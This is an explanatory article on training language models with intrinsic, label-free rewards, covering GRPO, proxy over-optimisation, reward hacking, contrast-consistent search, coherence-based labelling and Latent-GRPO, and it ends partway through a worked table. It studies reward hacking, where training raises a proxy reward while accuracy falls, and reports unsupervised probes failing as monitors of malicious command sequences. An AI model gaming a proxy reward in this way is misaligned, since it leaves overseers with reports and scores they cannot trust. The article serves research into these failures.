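# Rewards taken from a language model's own internals, and how they fail

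## How a model can be trained on a reward without labels

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of existing text, and many then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, a procedure scores the answer with a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The reward normally depends on a label, meaning a correct answer or a judgement from outside the model. For a maths problem, the label can be a number in an answer key, but for an essay it has to be somebody's opinion.

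In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried to train models without labels by using intrinsic rewards, which are computed from the model itself, for example from how confident it is or how often its answers agree. These rewards need no answer key, so in principle they extend to questions that nobody has answered yet. But because they measure something other than correctness, training can raise the reward while accuracy falls.

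### From hidden states to sampled text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector up through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two corrections: attention brings in material from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms what has accumulated at that position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes one layer as

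$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at that layer and token. Other authors call it an "activation" or "representation". The number of entries varies by model; the hidden states that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Silence the Judge* have 1,024.

After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a large matrix $W_U$, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities:

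$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

Here LN is the rescaling step. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system then draws one token at random from this distribution, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. It appends the token to the text and repeats these steps. Because each draw is random, one prompt can produce many different responses. Each sampled response is called a rollout.

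An intrinsic reward can be computed from a model's hidden states, its next-token probabilities or its finished text. Zhang and colleagues use hidden states, rewarding a response when its last hidden state lies close to those of the other responses to the same prompt. Methods that reward confidence use the probabilities, and methods that reward the most frequent answer use the finished text. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares a large set of methods that use probabilities, which it calls "certainty-based", or finished answers, which it calls "ensemble-based". Its taxonomy has no category for methods that use hidden states. The last hidden state determines the probabilities through the softmax equation, and the probabilities govern the text, so a single change of weights can change all three.

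### Learning from a group of rollouts

Both of these groups train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does away with that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, scores each one, and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of rollout $i$, meaning how strongly training should favour or discourage it, is

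$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when every rollout earns the same. In that case all the advantages are zero and the prompt teaches nothing.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6, and four rollouts end in 102, 96, 96 and 112. The label is 102, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation, in the version that *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) spells out, divides by the group size of four and comes to 0.433. The right answer therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. Now take away the label and reward the most frequent answer instead:

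| Final answer | Reward from the label | Advantage | Reward from the vote | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1 |
| 96 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 96 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 112 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

The formula does not depend on where $R$ came from, so swapping in an intrinsic reward is easy. In this group, the swap also reverses the update, which now makes 96 more likely and 102 less likely.

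Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it magnifies small differences in rewards that vary continuously, such as confidence scores or distances between hidden states, even if those differences are only noise. Rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 produce almost exactly the same advantages as 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, namely −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

In the basic form of the method, the advantage then applies to every token of its rollout, whether the step was sound or not. Two mechanisms limit how much the model changes. One clips the update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling. The other penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* used this penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, while the default setup of He and colleagues omits it.

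### Why anyone would give up labels

The most useful labels are the most expensive to collect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-grained human feedback, expert annotation and step-by-step reasoning traces among the expensive kinds. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that large-scale annotation becomes less practical as tasks grow in number and complexity. He and colleagues point out that reliable labels may be unavailable at any price in fields where a model matches or exceeds the experts.

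One substitute is a rule that compares a final number with an answer key, but somebody has to supply the key, and few tasks outside mathematics and similar fields have answers that a rule can check. Another is a second language model acting as judge, which takes longer and has biases of its own. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one pass through a set of grade-school maths problems took a small model 768 minutes with GPT-4o as the judge and 435 with a rule. They simulated the judge at two queries a second, so the gap depends partly on that rate.

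Some label-free rewards come from outside the model. A compiler can run a program against tests, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. He et al. class these as external rewards and consider them more promising in the long term, since a proof checker stays equally reliable however the model changes. Intrinsic rewards are appealing where no such checker exists. Most of the experiments nevertheless use mathematics, because it has labels that researchers can withhold from training and then use to check whether the training worked.

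These methods are based on the hope that a model has more knowledge than its average answer shows. If its confident or frequent answers are right more often than its others, rewarding confidence or frequency should make its average answer more accurate. He et al. compare this prospect to pretraining, in which models learned from vast amounts of unlabelled text.

### Proxy rewards and over-optimisation

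A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for what is wanted, here correctness. Every intrinsic reward is a proxy, and optimising a proxy too far can make the true result worse. This problem is older than intrinsic rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it under controlled conditions. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in sufficient numbers, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true or "gold" reward. They trained other reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

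For reinforcement learning the gold curve fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for a given proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. A proxy with a smaller $\beta$ has a later peak, but it still has one. Training past that point is over-optimisation, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define as the regime where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward.

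Ordinary selection explains part of why the true reward falls short of the proxy. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, selecting the highest scores favours high noise as well as high quality. When the two have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true quality. But Gao and colleagues point out that under this simple model, with well-behaved noise, the true reward lags behind the proxy and never falls. They saw it fall rather than just level off, so either the noise was less well behaved or the proxy had errors of another kind, which optimisation exploited.

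Aouad and colleagues study how much optimisation a given amount of outside evidence can support. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$, where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, $\sigma$ the spread of quality among responses and $p$ the share of responses relevant to a prompt. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely matched the predicted shape. When the amount of data is what limits the gain, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the bound by a factor of only roughly 1.4. Label-free training uses no comparisons, so $M$ and the bound are both zero. That result does not carry over directly to pretrained models, because the theorem assumes that the starting model's choices carry no information about quality, and a pretrained model's choices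 carry some. It does show that any gain from an intrinsic reward must come from information the model already contains.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the definition of reward hacking that best fits this situation. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, here the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This test is stricter than the one for over-optimisation, because a model can be well past its peak true reward and still do better than it did before training.

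An invented example shows the break. Suppose that a proxy gives each of 100 responses a reward of 1 or 0, once before training and once after:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1, answer correct | 45 | 38 |
| Reward 1, answer wrong | 10 | 57 |
| Reward 0, answer correct | 15 | 2 |
| Reward 0, answer wrong | 30 | 3 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
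| Correlation of reward with correctness | 0.49 | 0 |

Before training, the proxy works fairly well for choosing among existing responses. Of the 55 responses that earn the reward, 45 (82%) are correct, compared with 60% of all responses. Training changes the responses, perhaps by teaching the model a brisk, certain manner that earns the reward whether or not the answer is correct. Nearly every response now scores 1, so the score no longer helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

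### Reward accuracy

Researchers who have kept labels aside can watch for this during training by tracking reward accuracy, the share of rollouts for which the proxy reward equals the reward a correct label would have given. In the invented table, reward accuracy drops from 75% to 41%. It is 25% for the group that multiplied 17 by 6, because only the rollout ending in 112 gets the same reward that a correct label would have given it.

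Zuo and colleagues call a rollout like that a "lucky hit". The vote chose the wrong answer, but 112 is also wrong and differs from it, so the reward of 0 is correct. Lucky hits can be very common. When Zuo and colleagues applied a voting reward to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the vote initially picked the right answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

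Suppose the most frequent answer to a problem is wrong and has a share $m$ of the rollouts, while the correct answer has a share $c$. The reward is wrong for exactly those two sets of rollouts, so reward accuracy on that problem is $1 - m - c$. With $m$ at 0.15 and $c$ at 0.05, it is 80%. That figure overstates the quality of the reward, because every rollout that training encouraged was wrong, and the reward was correct only in giving zero to other wrong answers. If training then concentrates the model on the same wrong answer until $m$ reaches 1, reward accuracy falls to zero, although the vote still picks the same answer as before.

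This form of reward accuracy also requires rewards of 0 or 1. Confidence scores vary continuously, so He and colleagues instead check whether the highest-scoring response to each prompt is correct.

### Wrong from the start, or wrong because of training

Accuracy can fall during training because of two different faults. One is that the reward may already favor wrong answers on some problems before training begins. He et al. trained a small model on one problem at a time with a confidence reward, and on some problems the highest-scoring response was wrong for almost all of training. Training on those problems made the model more confident in a mistake it already tended to make. A modest set of labels would reveal this fault before training.

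The other fault develops during training. In a longer run on about 17,000 maths problems, He and colleagues found that training with a voting reward at first matched training with real labels on three benchmarks. Later, the voting reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark accuracy both fell. Checking the model before this training gives limited warning, because the responses that break the proxy may still be very rare. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a proxy can count as well correlated even if it is arbitrarily far off on behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows.

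Gao and colleagues' proxy was a separate network that stayed fixed while the language model changed. An intrinsic reward usually comes from the model being trained, so the way the reward is measured changes during training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states shift as training goes on, and they recompute their reference point for every batch. This keeps the reward in step with the model's current hidden states, but it provides no outside check on whether those states are still related to correctness. Computing the reward from a frozen copy of the model would keep the measurement fixed, but the model in training could still learn to write responses that the frozen copy scores incorrectly.

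## Searching activations for truth: contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made the first well-known attempt to read correct answers from a model's hidden states without labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They were worried that a model could produce false text despite having the information to answer correctly. A model that learns to imitate people can repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns from human ratings can make errors that the raters miss. If the hidden states still separate true statements from false ones, it might be possible to take the answer from them and ignore the text.

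Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off hidden states. It leaves the language model's weights fixed and uses no reward. Other researchers have since turned readings of hidden states into rewards, either by clustering, as Zhang and colleagues do, or by scoring responses with probes. The faults of CCS matter for those rewards because the faults appear even in a model that reinforcement learning has not changed.

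### Training a probe on contradictory answers

CCS works on questions with two possible answers. It turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that are identical except for the answer at the end. For "Are cats mammals?", one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model processes both texts, and CCS keeps the hidden state at the last token of each. Exactly one of the texts is true, but CCS has no information about which.

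The two hidden states also differ for a dull reason, which is that one follows the word "Yes" and the other follows "No". To remove that difference, CCS normalises each half separately. It subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts, $\mu^+$, from each "Yes" text, and does likewise for the "No" texts:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+ \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

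Here $\phi(x)$ is the hidden state for text $x$, and $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the "Yes" and "No" versions of question $i$. The probe then converts each normalised state into a probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}\tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

where $\theta$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With no labels to fit, training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make the sum of two losses small:

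$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the confidence loss penalizes the probe unless at least one of the two is close to 0. To answer a question, CCS averages $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ and returns "Yes" if the average is above 0.5.

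Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a hidden state has only two entries. The "Yes" text about cats gives (5, 3) and the "No" text gives (1, −1), while the averages over the whole dataset are (5, 1) and (1, 1). Normalisation leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2). Four possible probes would do the following:

| Probe | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
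| Weights (0, 1), $b = 0$ | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.014 | Yes |
| Weights (0, −1), $b = 0$ | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.014 | No |
| Weights (0, 0), $b = 0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | Undecided |
| Weights (0, 0), $b$ very negative | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Undecided |

Without normalisation, a probe with weights (1, 0) and $b = -3$ would also produce 0.88 and 0.12. It would give the same outputs for every pair with those first entries, so its loss would be low and its answer would always be "Yes".

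The probes with weights (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the same loss but give opposite answers, because the loss does not determine which end of a direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy. This uses labels to a small extent, though they describe a way to avoid it in principle.

They also tried a simpler variant, contrastive representation clustering, which drops the two losses and makes no reference to negation or probability. It subtracts the normalised "No" state from the normalised "Yes" state, which gives (0, 4) for the cats question. A question whose correct answer is "No" might give (0, −4). Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component, and the method splits the questions into two groups by whether their values along it are above or below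 zero.

### What the probe recovered

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and questions about a passage. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the top-principal-component variant 70.1%. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that split their answers evenly between the two options. A logistic regression probe trained with labels on the same hidden states reached 83.7%, so the hidden states contained much information about the answers that CCS missed.

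Some results suggested that CCS had found something general. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. In another test, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions in the same position had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar prompt rather than from the model imitating errors in its text while its hidden states stayed accurate.

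Burns and colleagues argued that CCS works because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and few other features in a model should behave like that.

### Other features with an equally low loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this argument fails. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "z", and let $h(q)$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Now imagine a probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Its losses are

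$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0 \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

because either $h$ or $1-h$ must be 0. "Are cats mammals?" has no "z", so this probe answers "No" with a loss of zero, which beats the 0.014 of the correct probe in the table.

Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing both of a question's probabilities, $p$, with $1-p$ flips the answer but leaves their sum exactly as far from 1 as before. Flipping the right questions can therefore turn any probe into one with the same loss and any desired set of answers. The proof needs a small correction to the confidence loss, which in its original form accounts for probabilities near 0 but not those near 1.

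These theorems show that bad probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. A linear probe can only read features that the model represents along a direction, so it may be unable to express "contains a z". Farquhar and colleagues make the same point, and say that the probe found by training depends on which feature is most prominent in the hidden states, which may or may not be truth.

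The researchers therefore added prominent features on purpose. In one experiment, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, read film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The accuracy of both CCS and PCA on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance level. PCA predicted the added word well. CCS results varied across 50 runs that differed only in the probe's random starting weights, but in a substantial number of runs it predicted the word with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression with labels could still classify the reviews, so the hidden states still contained information about their sentiment.

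Real datasets rarely contain anything like "Banana" and "Shed", so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen verdict on each review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. A single mention of her view was enough to cause this with Chinchilla and T5, an older model. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more robust, so the researchers repeated the opinion several times to get a similar result.

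In a subtler version, the prompt contained examples in which Alice misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it didn't include her verdict on the text in question. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. PCA was mostly accurate on both kinds of text.

The probes may have found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs. But Farquhar and colleagues caution that when the prompt gave her verdict, a more mundane feature would explain the result equally well, namely whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text match. Under either explanation, the probe had a low loss but did not track the review.

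### Normalising each cluster separately

The "Banana" result is a little puzzling because both texts in a pair end in the same word, which should cancel out when a method compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Models seem to represent some combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of two features is present, along separate directions. Changing "negative" to "positive" can then move the hidden state one way along such a direction in a "Banana" prompt and the opposite way in a "Shed" prompt.

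Suppose this difference is +2 for every "Banana" pair and −2 for every "Shed" pair. Its average over the dataset is zero, so ordinary normalisation does not remove it. The pairs still form two groups with opposite values, which give a low CCS loss and a high variance.

Low loss and high variance tend to go together. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" states along some direction. After normalisation both have a mean of zero, so

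$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E(X^2) + E(Y^2) - 2E(XY)$$

Laurito and colleagues interpret the squared terms as confidence, because they grow as the states move away from zero. They interpret the last term as consistency, because it adds to the variance when the two states have opposite signs. CCS and PCA therefore favour similar directions despite their different motivations. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would have.

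Cluster normalisation is meant to remove the distraction before the probe trains. It averages the two hidden states in each pair, which should cancel any information about which of them is true, and then groups pairs with similar averages. In the example, "Banana" pairs would form one cluster and "Shed" pairs another. Within each cluster, it then subtracts each half's average from the hidden states in that half, which removes the +2 and the −2. The difference between true and false remains, because each cluster contains questions with both answers.

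With Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, the accuracies were as follows:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's verdict | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's verdict | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

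This is an improvement in three of the four cases, though the labelled probe still does much better. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than the earlier work had reported. They could not reproduce the result about Alice and companies on any of the three models they tried; ordinary CCS was already accurate on all three.

Cluster normalisation does not stop the wording of the prompt from changing what the probe finds. On a set of tricky true-or-false claims, CCS reached 66% accuracy with a plain prompt and 76% with one that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, it reached 65% and 76%. There is no distracting feature to remove here, and no principled way to say which prompt brings out the model's own knowledge. A model that can write in the voice of many people may represent what each of them would call true, and each set of beliefs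 can be as consistent under negation as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem even if they add further consistency requirements.

The remedy, cluster normalisation, also did poorly in a later test. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to grade-school maths problems, along with a remark that a professor favoured one of the two. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve on ordinary normalisation for either CCS or PCA.

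### Searching for labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, put a stronger requirement in place of negation. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses the model's output probabilities and does not look at hidden states. It searches for a set of pseudo-labels, answers that it treats as correct because the model's own outputs favour them. The aim is a set in which each label is easy to predict from all the others. The score of a labelled dataset $D$ is

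$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example $x_i$, the model assigns a probability to the label $y_i$ given the other examples and their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled "true". $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

A set that labelled every example "true" would be very predictable but useless. The penalty for contradictions is meant to exclude such a set, but it is small. At the starting value of $\alpha = 50$, raising one label's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 29 points to the score, whereas a contradiction subtracts only a point or two. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

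The search begins with random labels on about eight examples. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor start. It can also return to an example and relabel it. When the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, final accuracy dropped only moderately.

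They then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on labels from outside:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which of two responses is better? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The outside labels for the last task are noisy single judgements by crowdworkers, while the test compares models with the majority judgement of four people. The CCS figures come from whichever layer gave the highest accuracy, which favours CCS. But CCS trained a small probe on a fixed model, while ICM's labels were used for fine-tuning, so better labels may not account for the whole gap.

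Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train reward models, networks that score responses for use in reinforcement learning. They tested these on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. Reward models trained on 5,000 ICM labels outperformed ones trained on 512 professional-quality human labels, by 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. When there were also 5,000 human labels, ICM did slightly better with Haiku and worse with Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so the human labels contained information there that ICM did not elicit from the model.

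The researchers then trained two Claude 4 Sonnet assistants by reinforcement learning, one with rewards from the ICM reward model and the other with rewards from a human-supervised one. The two scored about the same on average, but the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. An early version of the paper, published on Anthropic's alignment site, used Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that the ICM assistant won 60% of direct comparisons. In both versions another reward model judged the assistants, so the results show how highly that model rated them, which is a proxy for how good they are.

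### Coherent labels and the wrong concept

Accuracy alone does not explain why ICM's labels work. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, and models did considerably worse with the corrupted set. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) repeats the comparison on four datasets about people's opinions and preferences, matching accuracy to within half a percentage point. Models did better with ICM's labels on all four, by roughly eight points on the two that use survey questions. On one of those two, the equally accurate but incoherent labels helped no more than giving the model no examples.

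Unlike random errors, ICM's errors presumably follow from the same concept as its correct labels, so a model trained on the whole set learns a single concept. That helps if the concept is the intended one. If ICM has settled on a different concept, the model should learn the wrong one just as efficiently, although neither comparison tested this.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a result consistent with this reading. Maximising coherence is equivalent to preferring the labels with the shortest description, where the pretrained model determines the description length. The method should therefore do well when the model can express the intended concept in a short description.

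Wen and colleagues designed a task that ICM could not solve. They supposed that somebody likes poems about the sun, made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and asked for the better poem. The prompt did not mention the preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. Every method in this family has the same limit, because a search through the model's existing concepts cannot find a standard that only someone else knows.

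### Tests on less convenient data

In most of the benchmarks behind these successes, truth is the most obvious difference between the examples, correct and incorrect answers are about equally common, and every question has an answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these unusually favorable conditions and tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on them. They replaced ICM with a procedure that takes less compute, in which a model labels examples and then labels again using its earlier labels as a guide. They cite *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which studied such simple substitutes, as showing similar label accuracy with much less compute. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about ICM.

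The professor's remark cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2, as expected if the damage depends on how prominent a feature is. The result on a dataset of political statements was more worrying because the researchers had added nothing to the data. They asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method's predictions matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts.

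CCS and PCA became much worse when every solution in the training set was correct. In such a set, every text ending in "True" is true and every text ending in "False" is false. Normalisation subtracts the average of each half, so it removes the difference between true and false statements along with the difference between the two words. When every solution was wrong, both methods did at least as well as on balanced data, although normalisation should cause the same failure there. The researchers call this result surprising.

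In a more practical test, the methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. A method's score was the probability that it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they might well be in real monitoring, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing numbers, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion one.

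Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores, but all the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. Combining many probes, or adding labels from the easy task, helped in some tests but wasn't reliable in any. The researchers could see these failures because they had kept labels for every dataset with a right answer. Someone using the same methods where no labels exist would get confident answers and no sign that the probe was tracking politics.

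## Rewarding answers that cluster: Latent-GRPO

Unlike CCS, Latent-GRPO, a clustering method from Zhang and colleagues, changes the model whose hidden states it reads. It estimates the point around which the final hidden states of a group of responses cluster, and gives more reward to responses closer to that point. It uses no labels, judge or trained probe. An unrelated method with the same name, *Latent-GRPO* (2026), appeared three months later and trains models that do their intermediate reasoning in vectors rather than words.

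### The claim that correct answers cluster

The hidden state at the last token of a response can draw on everything the model has written, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a summary of the reasoning. They expect correct solutions to end in similar states, because different routes lead to the same conclusion. Incorrect solutions should end in scattered states, because they go wrong in many ways. This is plausible for a maths problem with one right answer and no common mistake. But if a common misreading leads many responses to the same wrong answer, those responses should cluster too, by the same reasoning.

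The paper's main evidence comes from one question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. GPT-4o scored 1,000 sampled responses to it, rating 913 correct and 34 incorrect. The other 53 presumably got scores in between. The correct responses were an average of 0.249 from the centre of the cluster and the incorrect ones 1.029, about four times as far.

Correct responses outnumbered incorrect ones by 27 to 1, so the centre was bound to fall among them whatever the hidden states represent. The result therefore doesn't show whether answers cluster because they are true or because they are popular. The averages also don't show that the incorrect responses were scattered, since 34 states packed tightly together at a distance of 1.029 would give the same figure, but a two-dimensional plot does show them spread out. Four similar plots, each for a single question, cover other datasets and model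 sizes, and the correct responses form the core in all of them. Testing questions that the model usually gets wrong could distinguish the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

They also formed groups of eight responses and compared how distance and an external model ranked them. The rank correlation reached 0.927 in the best group, and the two methods chose the same top response about 85% of the time. The 85% figure is hard to judge without knowing how many responses in each group were good. For the question with 1,000 responses, a random pick would be correct 91% of the time.

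### Scoring a group step by step

The algorithm behind the reward is iterative robust centroid estimation. It takes the last-layer hidden state $h_i$ at the final token of each response and divides it by its own length:

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{h_i}{\|h_i\|}$$

Every state now lies at distance 1 from the origin, so only its direction matters. The distance between two states is $2\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them.

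The algorithm averages the states in the group and rescales the average to length 1, which gives a first centroid $\mu$. It then measures the distance $d_i$ from each state to $\mu$, takes the standard deviation $\sigma$ of those distances, and uses a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve to weight the states:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-d_i^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

States near the centroid get large weights and distant ones get small weights. The next centroid is the weighted average, again rescaled to length 1:

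$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i w_i \tilde h_i}{\left\|\sum_i w_i \tilde h_i\right\|}$$

The algorithm repeats the weighting and averaging up to five times and stops early if the centroid barely moves. The raw reward is the negative distance $-d_i$. Min-max scaling then stretches the rewards so that the closest response gets 1 and the farthest gets 0:

$$R_i = \frac{d_{\max} - d_i}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

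Zhang and colleagues call the final $\mu$ a "truth centroid", but they calculate it only from the positions of the states. The reweighting reduces the influence of any response whose state is far from the others, whether its answer is right or wrong.

### A group in which most answers are wrong

As an invented example, suppose that a hidden state has only two entries, so that after normalisation each response is a point on a circle, given by its angle. Five of the eight responses make the same mistake and lie at 0, 3, −3, 6 and −6 degrees. The three correct ones lie at 55, 60 and 65 degrees. A gap of this size is realistic if the distances reported for the GSM8K question are between normalised states, because a distance of 1.029 then corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees.

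The plain average points to 22 degrees, which is between the two clusters but closer to the larger one. Distances from this average range from 0.27 to 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The correct responses together get about a quarter of one percent of the resulting weight. One update moves the centroid to about 4 degrees, and further updates leave it near 3.

| Angle | Answer | Weight in first update | Final reward | Advantage | Advantage with labels |
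|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | Wrong | 27% | 1.00 | +0.92 | −0.77 |
| 0° | Wrong | 12% | 0.96 | +0.83 | −0.77 |
| 6° | Wrong | 54% | 0.95 | +0.80 | −0.77 |
| −3° | Wrong | 5% | 0.91 | +0.71 | −0.77 |
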